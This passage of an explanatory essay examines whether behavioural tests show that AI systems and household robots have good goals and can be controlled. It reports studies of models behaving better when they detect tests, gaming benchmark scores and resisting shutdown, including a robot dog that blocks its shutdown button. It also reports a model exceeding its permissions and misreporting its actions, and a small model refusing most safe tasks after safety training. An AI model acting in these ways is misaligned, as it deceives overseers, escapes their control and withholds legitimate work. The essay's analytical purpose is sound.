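Stored answers are still a practical problem when a test is short or narrow. In the gaze experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues, participants chose between two squares six times, so a table with 126 entries could hold a response to every sequence of choices so far. The android ERICA kept conversations going for ten minutes with 80 scripts. Block expected something like this, and suggested that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, could match an ordinary, easily distracted person.

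His argument also shows that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Shieber's calculation rules out one of them but leaves many others. For instance, the software for either version of the dishwasher robot would fit easily on an ordinary computer.

### Does a body change Block's argument?

Block thought his argument applied equally to a robot. Measurements from cameras and other sensors can be rounded to small enough steps without affecting the robot's behaviour. The robot can then receive only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence of inputs.

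The robot's table would be even more impractical than the one for conversation. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots, so the robot would need far more entries for a single glance at the kitchen than the typing machine needs for an hour of conversation.

A body therefore makes a pure lookup machine much harder to build, but it doesn't affect the logical argument. Harnad's defence of his robot test against Searle's Chinese Room doesn't answer that argument either, because Block's robot has real sensors and uses the lookup table only to decide what to do.

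A physical test can still be easy to pass with stored behaviour. If the cup is always in the same place, an arm can replay one recorded movement and succeed every time. Moving the cup, or blocking the way as Zillich suggested, does more to rule this out than just requiring the system to have a body.

### When is a pass evidence of good goals?

A pass is evidence of good goals only if a system with bad goals would be less likely to pass. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let "good" mean that the system has the goals its makers wanted, and "bad" that it doesn't:

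$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose the makers are 90% confident before the test that the goals are good, and a good system passes 98% of the time. If a bad system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to about 98%:

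$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.9}{0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1} \approx 0.98$$

If a bad system would pass 95% of the time, the same calculation gives about 90%, so the makers learn almost nothing from the pass, even though the system did exactly as well as before.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a household robot. But the calculation shows why it matters how often a system with the wrong goals would also pass. Company demonstrations usually show only how often the system passes.

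Repeating the test may not help. Suppose the 20% figure arises because one in five bad systems can recognise the test and always behaves well in it, while the others always fail. After ten passes in a row, the makers should be only about 97% confident that their system is good, slightly less than after one pass, because good systems occasionally fail by accident and the bad systems that recognise the test never fail. The makers can learn a lot from a thousand trials about reliability under the same conditions, but very little about what the robot would do if it thought nobody was checking.

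### Why a capable system might pass either way

A capable system with the wrong goals may pass without deceiving anyone, because good behaviour also serves those goals, as it did for the dishwasher robot on ordinary evenings.

A robot may also pass because it recognises that it is being tested and that failing would lead its makers to change it. This is more likely in a capable system, which can notice more signs of a test and work out what the testers want to see. A less capable system with bad goals would often reveal them. Greater ability can therefore make a pass weaker evidence of good goals, even though it makes the robot better at its job.

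Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI measured this kind of evaluation awareness in September 2025. Their tasks let a model act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's model o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

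These results show that the trained model may behave differently in a test than elsewhere, though not that it was secretly hostile. We therefore can't assume that the 0.4% figure holds in ordinary use.

A model can also pass by exploiting how a test is scored. In June 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on how METR counted cheating. For example, a model that solved 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheated on 20 and failed 30 would score 50% if cheating counted as failure, 70% if it counted as success, and 62.5% if the testers left those tasks out. A single score would not show that the model sometimes tried to raise its score instead of doing the task.

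Cheating of this kind is evidence of a goal the testers didn't want, but it may have an ordinary explanation. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and the instructions may not make clear which shortcuts are forbidden.

Both examples come from software tasks. No comparable measurement seems to exist for robots yet, so it would be wrong to say that robots have been shown to behave well only during tests. Many robots in these experiments couldn't have done so, because a program that decides when to press a button can't recognise an experiment. The risk is more realistic when a general-purpose language model controls the robot, as GPT-6 Astra did in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Such a model might recognise a simulated kitchen from its graphics, or a laboratory from tape on the floor and a researcher repeatedly putting a cup back in place.

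### Imitation tests reward concealment

Another problem with testing whether a machine can pass as human is that a machine that admits what it is will almost always fail. Some researchers instruct the model not to reveal that it is an AI. In the speech test, the researchers removed conversations in which a system had revealed that it was an AI, so those honest answers didn't count against it.

If one model refuses to claim to be human and another claims to be human whenever it helps, the second will pass more often. By Bayes' rule, a pass then makes it more likely that the model is willing to deceive people, so it is poor evidence of good intentions.

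Even this conclusion is uncertain if the model was only following its prompt. To find out whether it deceives people on its own initiative, researchers would have to give it an ordinary task without the instruction to pretend, and see what it says when someone sincerely asks whether it is human.

### How to get better evidence from behaviour

The most useful tests put the robot in situations where different goals lead to different actions. For the dishwasher robot, one evening with the dishwasher full is more informative than a hundred with room inside. The testers can also cover the camera above the tap. If the robot wants a clean kitchen, it should carry on washing up, but if it wants a good picture of the sink, it may stop. However, testers can only design such tests for wrong goals they have thought of. A robot might pass both tests and turn out to care about the noise level, which nobody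 had thought to vary.

Changing the incentives can help as well. Testers might make it much quicker to hide a broken glass than to report it, and let the robot believe that no one will check. If it still reports the glass, that is better evidence of honesty than a report made under supervision. But an artificial temptation can look like a test, and a capable system may behave well for exactly that reason. Testers can make the situation more realistic, though they can't easily be sure that the system was fooled. (Telling the robot to stop halfway through a job is also informative, but it mainly tests whether people can control it.)

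Long observation gives unusual situations time to occur. It also makes pretence harder, because a system that behaves well only when watched has to guess correctly every time whether it is being watched. A family that keeps records on a household robot for three years will probably see it deal with a full dishwasher, but may never see the one situation in which its goals lead to serious harm. A software update can also change those goals overnight.

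Looking inside a system can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Anyone who opened up Block's machine would find the stored conversations and know that it was looking up its replies. Most AI models are much harder to understand. Reading a model's written reasoning helped Apollo Research and OpenAI discover that the model was treating the situation as a possible test, but this reasoning doesn't necessarily include everything that affects a model's decision. If developers train a model to stop writing suspicious thoughts, they may remove the evidence without removing the behaviour. Researchers can look for patterns in a model's internal activity instead, but a pattern that accompanies deception in one set of examples may not do so in a new one.

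## Does passing show that a machine can be controlled?

People may be able to keep a robot safe without knowing its goals, as long as they can stop or redirect it. A robot with a bad goal does little harm if it halts whenever someone says "stop". The example of the toddler and the hot oil showed that good goals don't make a robot controllable, so control has to be tested separately.

### The parts of control

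A robot can have some parts of controllability without the others:

| Part of control | A test in the kitchen | What a person might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops when told | Say "stop" while it is wiping the table | Finish the table first |
| It changes course when told | Send it to the table when it is halfway to the sink | Argue that the sink is better |
| It stays within its permission | Ask it to tidy the worktop, where there are some letters | Read the letters |
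| It refuses dangerous orders | Tell it to put a tea towel on a lit hob | Obey to avoid an argument |
| People can foresee its movements | Pause it as it reaches out, and ask onlookers what it will pick up | Turn round suddenly with a knife |

An imitation test checks none of these, because the judge decides only whether a person or a program is in control. Everything in the last column is ordinary human behaviour, so a perfect imitation of a person would include it. Disobedience can even help a machine pass. When Turing's imaginary interrogator asks for a sonnet, the candidate seems more human because it declines.

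The parts of control can also conflict. A robot that obeys every order will obey dangerous ones, but one that judges orders for itself may wrongly refuse an important one. A robot's makers could let it refuse any order except "stop", but even stopping can be dangerous when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

### Tests of shutdown

It is hard to define what it means for a machine to stop when told. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a definition by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The machine must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. A robot that halts at every press would still fail if it tried to hide the button. The competence requirement rules out a robot that is easy to stop because it never does anything. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press, since a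 machine about to do great harm should perhaps encourage people to switch it off.

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, first tested shutdown resistance with text alone. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

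Schlatter et al. report that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate of interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

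In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research then had a language model patrol a room by controlling a robot dog. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and the dog was due to shut down at its next action after someone pressed it. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common, but did not eliminate it in simulation.

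With only ten trials, the true rate for the physical robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so its lower figure may be due to chance. A short demonstration could also have missed the problem. If the dog resists 30% of the time, someone who watches three trials has about a one in three chance of seeing it comply every time.

These results don't show that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning of the model Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's text test and concludes that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It also reports that the resistance vanished once the prompt gave shutdown priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model that was trying to preserve itself should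 have resisted more after being told this.

Thorstad makes three further criticisms of the text study. Nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. He concludes that the study is weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which seems right.

For a household robot, though, the reason for the resistance matters less. A robot that carries on because it gives the washing-up priority has still failed to stop, and a father who shouts "stop" won't add that this overrides all earlier instructions. A switch that cuts the power directly doesn't depend on the model's output, which is one reason safety standards require emergency stops on industrial robots.

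### Why would a machine let people switch it off?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used a simple model, *The Off-Switch Game*, to work out when a machine has reason to allow shutdown. Suppose a robot is about to throw away some papers on the kitchen table. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they are rubbish and a 40% chance that they are a child's homework. Throwing away rubbish is worth 10 points to the family, and throwing away homework costs it 10. The father knows which they are and can reach the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the family, but doesn't know what that is:

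| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Papers are homework (40%) | Expected points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw them away at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and let the father decide | +10 (he lets it continue) | 0 (he switches it off) | 6 |

Waiting is best because the father will press the switch only if the robot is about to make a mistake. If U is the value of the action to the family, the benefit of waiting is:

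$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Here Δ is 6 − 2, or 4 points. If the robot becomes 90% sure that the papers are rubbish, Δ falls to 1 point, and at 99% it falls to 0.1. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, so avoiding even a small delay would be a reason to go ahead.

The father may also make mistakes. Let p be the robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish (at least 50%), and ε the probability that the father makes the wrong choice, whichever kind of papers they are. In this example, the benefit of waiting becomes:

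$$\Delta = 10\,(1 - p - \varepsilon)$$

The robot should therefore wait only if it is more likely to be wrong about the papers than the father is. If it is 99% sure and he is wrong 5% of the time, waiting lowers its expected score by 0.4 points, so it has a reason to stop him from using the switch. Such a robot is most likely to resist when it is confident, and its confidence may be mistaken.

This argument depends on the robot having the same goal as the family. If its only goal were an empty table, the father's decision would give it no useful information, and it would have no reason to wait. Developers also do not usually give language models explicit payoffs, so the game describes one possible reason for compliance rather than how current robots work.

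Suppose the father presses the switch and the robot stops. The robot may have been unsure about the papers and treated the press as information, or its makers may have trained it to stop at every press, however sure it is. It may also have had no way to resist, or it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Stopping once is consistent with all of these explanations, which lead to different predictions about the next press.

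Testers can separate some of the possible reasons for stopping by changing what the robot knows. For example, they could let it see that the papers are last month's newspapers and then press the switch anyway. A robot that had stopped only because it was unsure would now have less reason to stop, whereas a robot trained to stop at every press should still stop.

A machine could be sure of itself and still obey, as Thorstad illustrates with the example of a dog. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but once Thorstad asks it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does. A robot could similarly prefer to finish a job unless someone tells it to stop.

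Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it stays on will try to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A robot that objected to interfering with its button would not meet this assumption, so the proof would not apply to it.

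### Can models recognise and refuse dangerous orders?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise physical hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) built the first version from hospital injury reports and from pictures of homes and offices to which an AI system had added hazards. Models then judged whether instructions were undesirable, such as an order to leave a kitchen with the stove on. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the test set. The highest agreement with the human labels was 84.3%, from a model given a written list of rules.

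*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. The written scenarios were the easiest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. But when models had to say how an action would change the risk, the top score was 74%. A robot needs to predict the effects of actions more than it needs to identify likely injuries, because it has to choose between actions.

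In the videos, models had to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Even an error that small can make a robot too late to stop a child from touching a stove.

The images tested whether models respect the limits of a particular robot. For example, a model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kg with each arm and must not lift anything over 20 kg, and then have to point to the objects it can safely pick up. Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues trained one model on 200 further examples, and it broke the rules less often than any of the major models, so some of these errors may be fairly easy to fix.

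These were 2025 models, but newer ones also have trouble. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested models on 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of images. The model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. An answer was fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the hazard where there was one, and proposed a workable next step. These are some of the results for the sequences:

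| Model | Fully correct | Harmful orders it would carry out | Safe tasks it would not simply carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 27.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

The last row shows why a refusal test needs safe orders as well as dangerous ones. After the training, the small model Qwen3.5-4B no longer agreed to any harmful orders, but it also held back on almost three quarters of the safe tasks. It handed over to a person in 55.6% of the cases it should have been able to fix by itself, up from 7.1%. A robot that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful orders, but its owners would soon look for a way to turn the refusals off.

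A model may recognise a hazard but fail to plan for it adequately. In some sequences, the right response was to go ahead with precautions. When GPT-6 Astra chose this response and identified the hazard correctly, its plan was still inadequate 27.1% of the time.

Cui and colleagues used AI-generated images because many of the hazards would be too dangerous to stage, so no robot moved in these tests. The answer key is also imperfect. When three other experts labelled 320 of the examples, their majority verdict matched the key for 94.0% of the single images and 91.7% of the sequences, still far above any model's score. Each example requires a decision about a fixed goal, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a robot follows a new order given halfway through a job.

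Newer tests cover more of what a robot does while working. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model in charge of a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when it is unsure. Google also reports in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) that its model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. This ability is valuable, but it is different from stopping when told to by someone across the room, who may have noticed something the robot hasn't.

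*ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but doesn't certify the whole robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own certification scheme, but the objection is sound. For example, an order to heat oil may be fine in a restaurant kitchen but dangerous in a nursery.

Tests with ordinary orders can also miss deliberate misuse. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have induced robots run by language models to accept harmful orders.

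### Staying within permission

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in the company's tests, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

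Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Jain described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within limits. A household robot would face the same problem. If it is sent for a cup and the cupboard is locked, a persistent robot may force the lock or borrow a cup from next door. A test that counted only finished jobs would give it a higher score than a robot that came back to ask.

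OpenAI tested a software agent, not a robot, but the tests show how failures and passes differ as evidence about control. If a company says that its machine always stays within its permissions, one clear failure disproves the claim, but no number of passes can prove it, because the machine might fail in a situation that nobody tested.

Companies usually make weaker claims, such as that the machine exceeds its permission at most once in 1,000 tasks. One failure doesn't refute this, but a failure within the first ten tasks would be strong evidence against it, since a machine that good would fail so early only about 1% of the time. Ten passes would be much weaker evidence for the claim. By the formula for perfect records, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and that limit would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

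A failure counts against a machine only if the test was fair. Google DeepMind's findings suggest that some of the models in Palisade's text test failed because their instructions were ambiguous, not because they disregarded clear ones. Testers should therefore check that a person would have understood the limit set for the machine. A failure caused by an unclear instruction is still useful to know about, because families often give unclear instructions.

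Control also depends on how fast people react. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Even a 15-minute delay would be far too long with a robot in a kitchen.

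### Can people foresee what a robot will do?

A family can stop a robot in time only if they can see what it is about to do. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, argue that a humanoid robot's posture, gaze and movement need to be "legible", meaning that people can tell from them what the robot intends to do. They don't think a realistic face is necessary. A human appearance may even cause problems, because people expect a humanoid to understand and respond as a person would. Someone might step in front of a robot because its head is turned towards them, even though it hasn't detected them.

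*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan et al., 2013) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it is what people expect when they know the goal, and legible if it lets people who don't know the goal work it out quickly. Suppose a cup and a knife are next to each other on a table. The most predictable way for a robot to reach for the knife is in a straight line, but halfway there an onlooker may still not know which object it is reaching for. If the arm swings out towards the knife's side first, the movement is less direct, but its goal is clear much earlier.

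They score legibility by how much probability an observer gives to the true goal G as the movement unfolds over a time T:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G \mid \text{movement up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, so a movement scores well if people can guess its goal early. Testers can estimate the probabilities by pausing a video at several points and asking viewers what the robot is reaching for.

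A robot can move like a human and still be hard to predict. Footballers use feints to make opponents expect the wrong move, and a robot that copied those feints perfectly would be just as misleading. Conversely, exaggerated movements that make a robot's goal obvious might also reveal that it is a robot in an imitation test.

### Can anyone guarantee control?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no general method can guarantee that a sufficiently powerful machine will never harm people. The argument builds on the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's 1936 work. The problem is to write a checker that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

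No such checker can exist. If one did, someone could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read the text of any program and use the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. It would then run for ever if the checker's answer was "it stops", and stop if the answer was "it runs for ever". So when the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's answer about it is wrong either way.

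Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. Suppose a checker could tell, for every possible program, whether running it would ever hurt anyone. A robot could be programmed to run any harmless calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, tip hot oil over somebody. The robot would hurt someone only if the calculation finished, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

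The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't show that any particular robot is dangerous or can't be proved safe. A program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop, even though no method can decide this for all programs. Engineers can also use a cautious checker that answers "safe" or "don't know", and build only the designs it calls safe. They would reject some harmless designs, but they wouldn't need to solve the halting problem.

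Engineers can also make a design easier to check by limiting it. If a controller has a small, fixed number of states and runs for at most an hour, they can in principle check everything it might do. Checking everything is impractical for a large language model that receives video from a busy kitchen, because the number of possible inputs is enormous. Engineers would also need a mathematical definition of harm and an accurate model of the kitchen and the people in it.

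It is more practical to verify a small part of the robot. For example, engineers might put a simple limiter between the language model and the motors, and prove that the arm can never receive a command to move faster than 25 centimetres per second. If the hardware works, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. But it doesn't prevent harm that the arm can do at low speed, such as pouring hot oil on someone.

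## What evidence beyond a behavioural test do engineers and regulators ask for?

Engineers combine test results with evidence that doesn't come from watching the system in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, if the makers of the household robot want to sell it as a machine that hands things to people, their safety case could include a proof that its arm can't exceed a certain speed.

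### A safety case for handing someone a cup

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, outline how to assess a humanoid robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. A case for a family kitchen would need similar steps, and behavioural tests help more with some than with others:

| Step | What behavioural tests can add | What needs design analysis |
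| --- | --- | --- |
| State the claim | Whether people use the robot as expected | Which people, objects and rooms the claim covers |
| List the hazards | Hazards that nobody thought of | How each part could hurt someone, including when it fails |
| Limit force and speed | Measured impacts on a dummy hand | The worst case for every arm position and load |
| Add an independent stop | How far the arm travels after a stop | Whether a fault or the robot's own software could block the stop |
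| Test the whole robot | Most of the evidence | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Monitor it after release | Most of the evidence | What to record, and which results would lead to a recall |

"The robot is safe" is too vague a claim to check. A better one would be that when the robot hands a cup or plate to an adult in a kitchen, its arm never hits anyone with a force of more than 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack. (The figures in this example are invented.) A baby might need a much lower limit, and Pagliarani and colleagues recommend using the lower limit whenever the robot can't tell who is nearby.

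The hazards include a blow from the arm, fingers caught in the gripper, spilt tea and the robot falling over. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires makers to eliminate or minimise hazards through design first, then add protection, and then warn users about the remaining risks. For hot tea, a maker would first use a cup with a lid, then add a sensor that detects tilting, and finally put a warning in the manual.

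The speed limit follows from the force limit. If the moving arm has an effective mass m and hits something with stiffness k at speed v, and all its energy goes into squashing the surface, the peak force is:

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

With a mass of 4 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 25 centimetres per second, the force is about 79 newtons. Pagliarani and colleagues express the remaining room as a margin, which is positive while the force is within the limit:

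$$\rho = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}} = 1 - \frac{79}{100} = 0.21$$

If the robot picks up a 3 kg pan, the effective mass rises to 7 kg and the force to about 105 newtons, so the same speed is no longer acceptable. The engineers could lower the speed for heavy objects or leave pans out of the claim. They also have to allow for motors that keep pushing after contact, which this formula leaves out. The force limit applies only to blunt contact. The same force on one square millimetre instead of four square centimetres produces 400 times the pressure, so a fork needs its own analysis.

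The stop button should work independently of the language model. Testers can press it a thousand times and measure how far the arm travels before it stops, but they also need the wiring diagram to find out what happens if a cable breaks. In a good design, a broken cable stops the arm. Stopping must not create a new danger, so the brakes should hold the arm still and the gripper should keep hold of the cup. The Machinery Regulation makes clear that even a good button is only a backup. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and if that takes a second, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 25 centimetres in the meantime.

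The makers then test the whole robot with different people, objects and interruptions. Even if it completed 3,000 handovers without excessive force, the zero-failure formula would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%. At 20 handovers a day, the robot could fail once every 50 days on average, so the makers need the force analysis as well.

Tests can also check whether the robot estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Before each movement, the robot could make a low estimate of its safety margin, which the real margin should fall below at most 1% of the time. It would move only if this estimate were above zero, and otherwise do something safe, such as holding still. If the real margin fell below the estimate in 40 of 1,000 handovers (4%), the robot would be overconfident.

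After release, the makers would watch for injuries, near misses and worn parts. They would also need to know which software each robot was running, information that NHTSA lacked in its Tesla investigation. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. National authorities can request the log to check compliance.

### Why a simple protective layer is easier to verify

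Engineers can verify a speed limiter without analysing the learned controller, because the limiter ignores how the controller reached its decision. If the controller asks for a speed u and the maximum is v, the limiter passes on the smaller of the two:

$$u_{\text{out}} = \min(u, v)$$

The limit holds even if the controller has a bad goal or has been tampered with. Engineers still have to show that the limiter's hardware works, that nothing can bypass it and that the motors stay within the limit, but these are much smaller problems than predicting what the controller will do.

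More ambitious protective layers are harder to verify. A layer that keeps the arm half a metre from children is only as reliable as the camera system that locates them. Pagliarani and colleagues also warn that a layer that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly, which could spill the tea, or may have no safe movement left. They therefore want the controller itself to plan safe movements, with the protective layer as an extra.

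A robot can also do serious harm while staying within every limit on force and speed. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who work on the safety of physical AI, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler slowly and gently, with a positive force margin throughout. Giving someone the wrong medicine would be similar.

To prevent such harm, the robot has to recognise the object and the person and predict what could happen next. Hazard benchmarks show that models still sometimes get this wrong. The makers could avoid part of the problem by narrowing the robot's job. They might put electronic tags on the family's cups and plates, and have a simple circuit keep the gripper open unless it detects a tag. The robot then couldn't pick up an untagged knife, but it could still hand a toddler hot tea in a tagged cup.

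### What the current rules require

*Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1, is a standard for industrial robots from ISO, the main international standards body. It has separate sections on emergency stops, speed limits, stopping distances, and verification and validation. It also covers three ways for people to work near robots. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can slow down or stop when someone comes close, or it can limit its force so that contact does no harm. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision incorporated rules for such shared work that ISO had previously published separately. The standard excludes service robots and household products.

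ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for the kitchen robot. The abstract of its planned new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, describes requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots.

A robot on two legs raises another problem, because cutting its power may make it fall on someone. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for industrial robots that must actively balance. The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict public access, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots in homes.

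UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on safety cases. A safety case must show that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that nobody is supervising the driving, so an attentive driver can't make up for weak software. Waymo's crash data could be one part of a safety case. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a good argument, since *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

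| Rule | Latest published status | Does it cover a kitchen robot? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218-1 | Third edition, February 2025 (ISO) | No |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current; replacement at the final-draft stage since July 2025 (ISO) and still awaiting approval in June 2026 (ISO) | Yes |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 (ISO) | No |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023, still the most recent in June 2026 (UL) | No |
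| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; the older Directive 2006/42/EC applies until then (European Union) | Possibly |

The last answer is uncertain because the European Union excludes many household appliances from the Machinery Regulation and covers them under other product laws. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and carries things is harder to classify.

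Where the Regulation does apply, it has rules for autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. More generally, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A robot that behaved like Palisade's dog would break this rule.

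According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. An example would be a camera system that keeps learning and stops a robot arm when it sees a child. A learned controller that only chooses which cup to pick up wouldn't need this assessment if it has no safety function. Makers therefore have a legal as well as a technical incentive to keep safety functions simple and separate from the learned parts.

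None of these rules appears to treat human-likeness as evidence of safety, judging by the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements and the published scopes and contents of the standards. The Regulation comes closest by requiring some autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to communicate what they are going to do and why. A robot could meet the second requirement with a spoken warning and a light showing where its arm will move next, without being mistaken for a person.

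### The dispute over Europe's AI rules for machines

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the EU's general AI law, the AI Act, applies to machinery. Makers of machines with high-risk AI will mostly follow the Machinery Regulation instead of meeting the AI Act's technical requirements directly. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

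DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), an industry association's statement, welcomes the end of double assessments and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change takes AI safety components in machinery out of the direct scope of strict rules that could protect workers from injury or death.

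The change doesn't by itself mean a longer wait, because the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to the same date in 2028. But the new machinery rules could be weaker or late. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Evidence that people can rely on a robot appropriately

A robot can meet its force limits and still be hard to live with if people can't tell what it can do or will do next. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who calls a physical AI system trustworthy should provide evidence that its physical risk is bounded, that people can anticipate its behaviour, and that their expectations of it are accurate.

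For a cup handover, researchers could test the first by measuring contact forces and the second by asking people where and when the robot will release the cup. To check expectations, they could ask people how often the robot drops things or how hard its arm can push, and compare the answers with measurements. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. Suppose the robot completes 80% of handovers, half its users expect 95% and the other half expect 65%. The average expectation is right, but half the users trust the robot too much and half too little.

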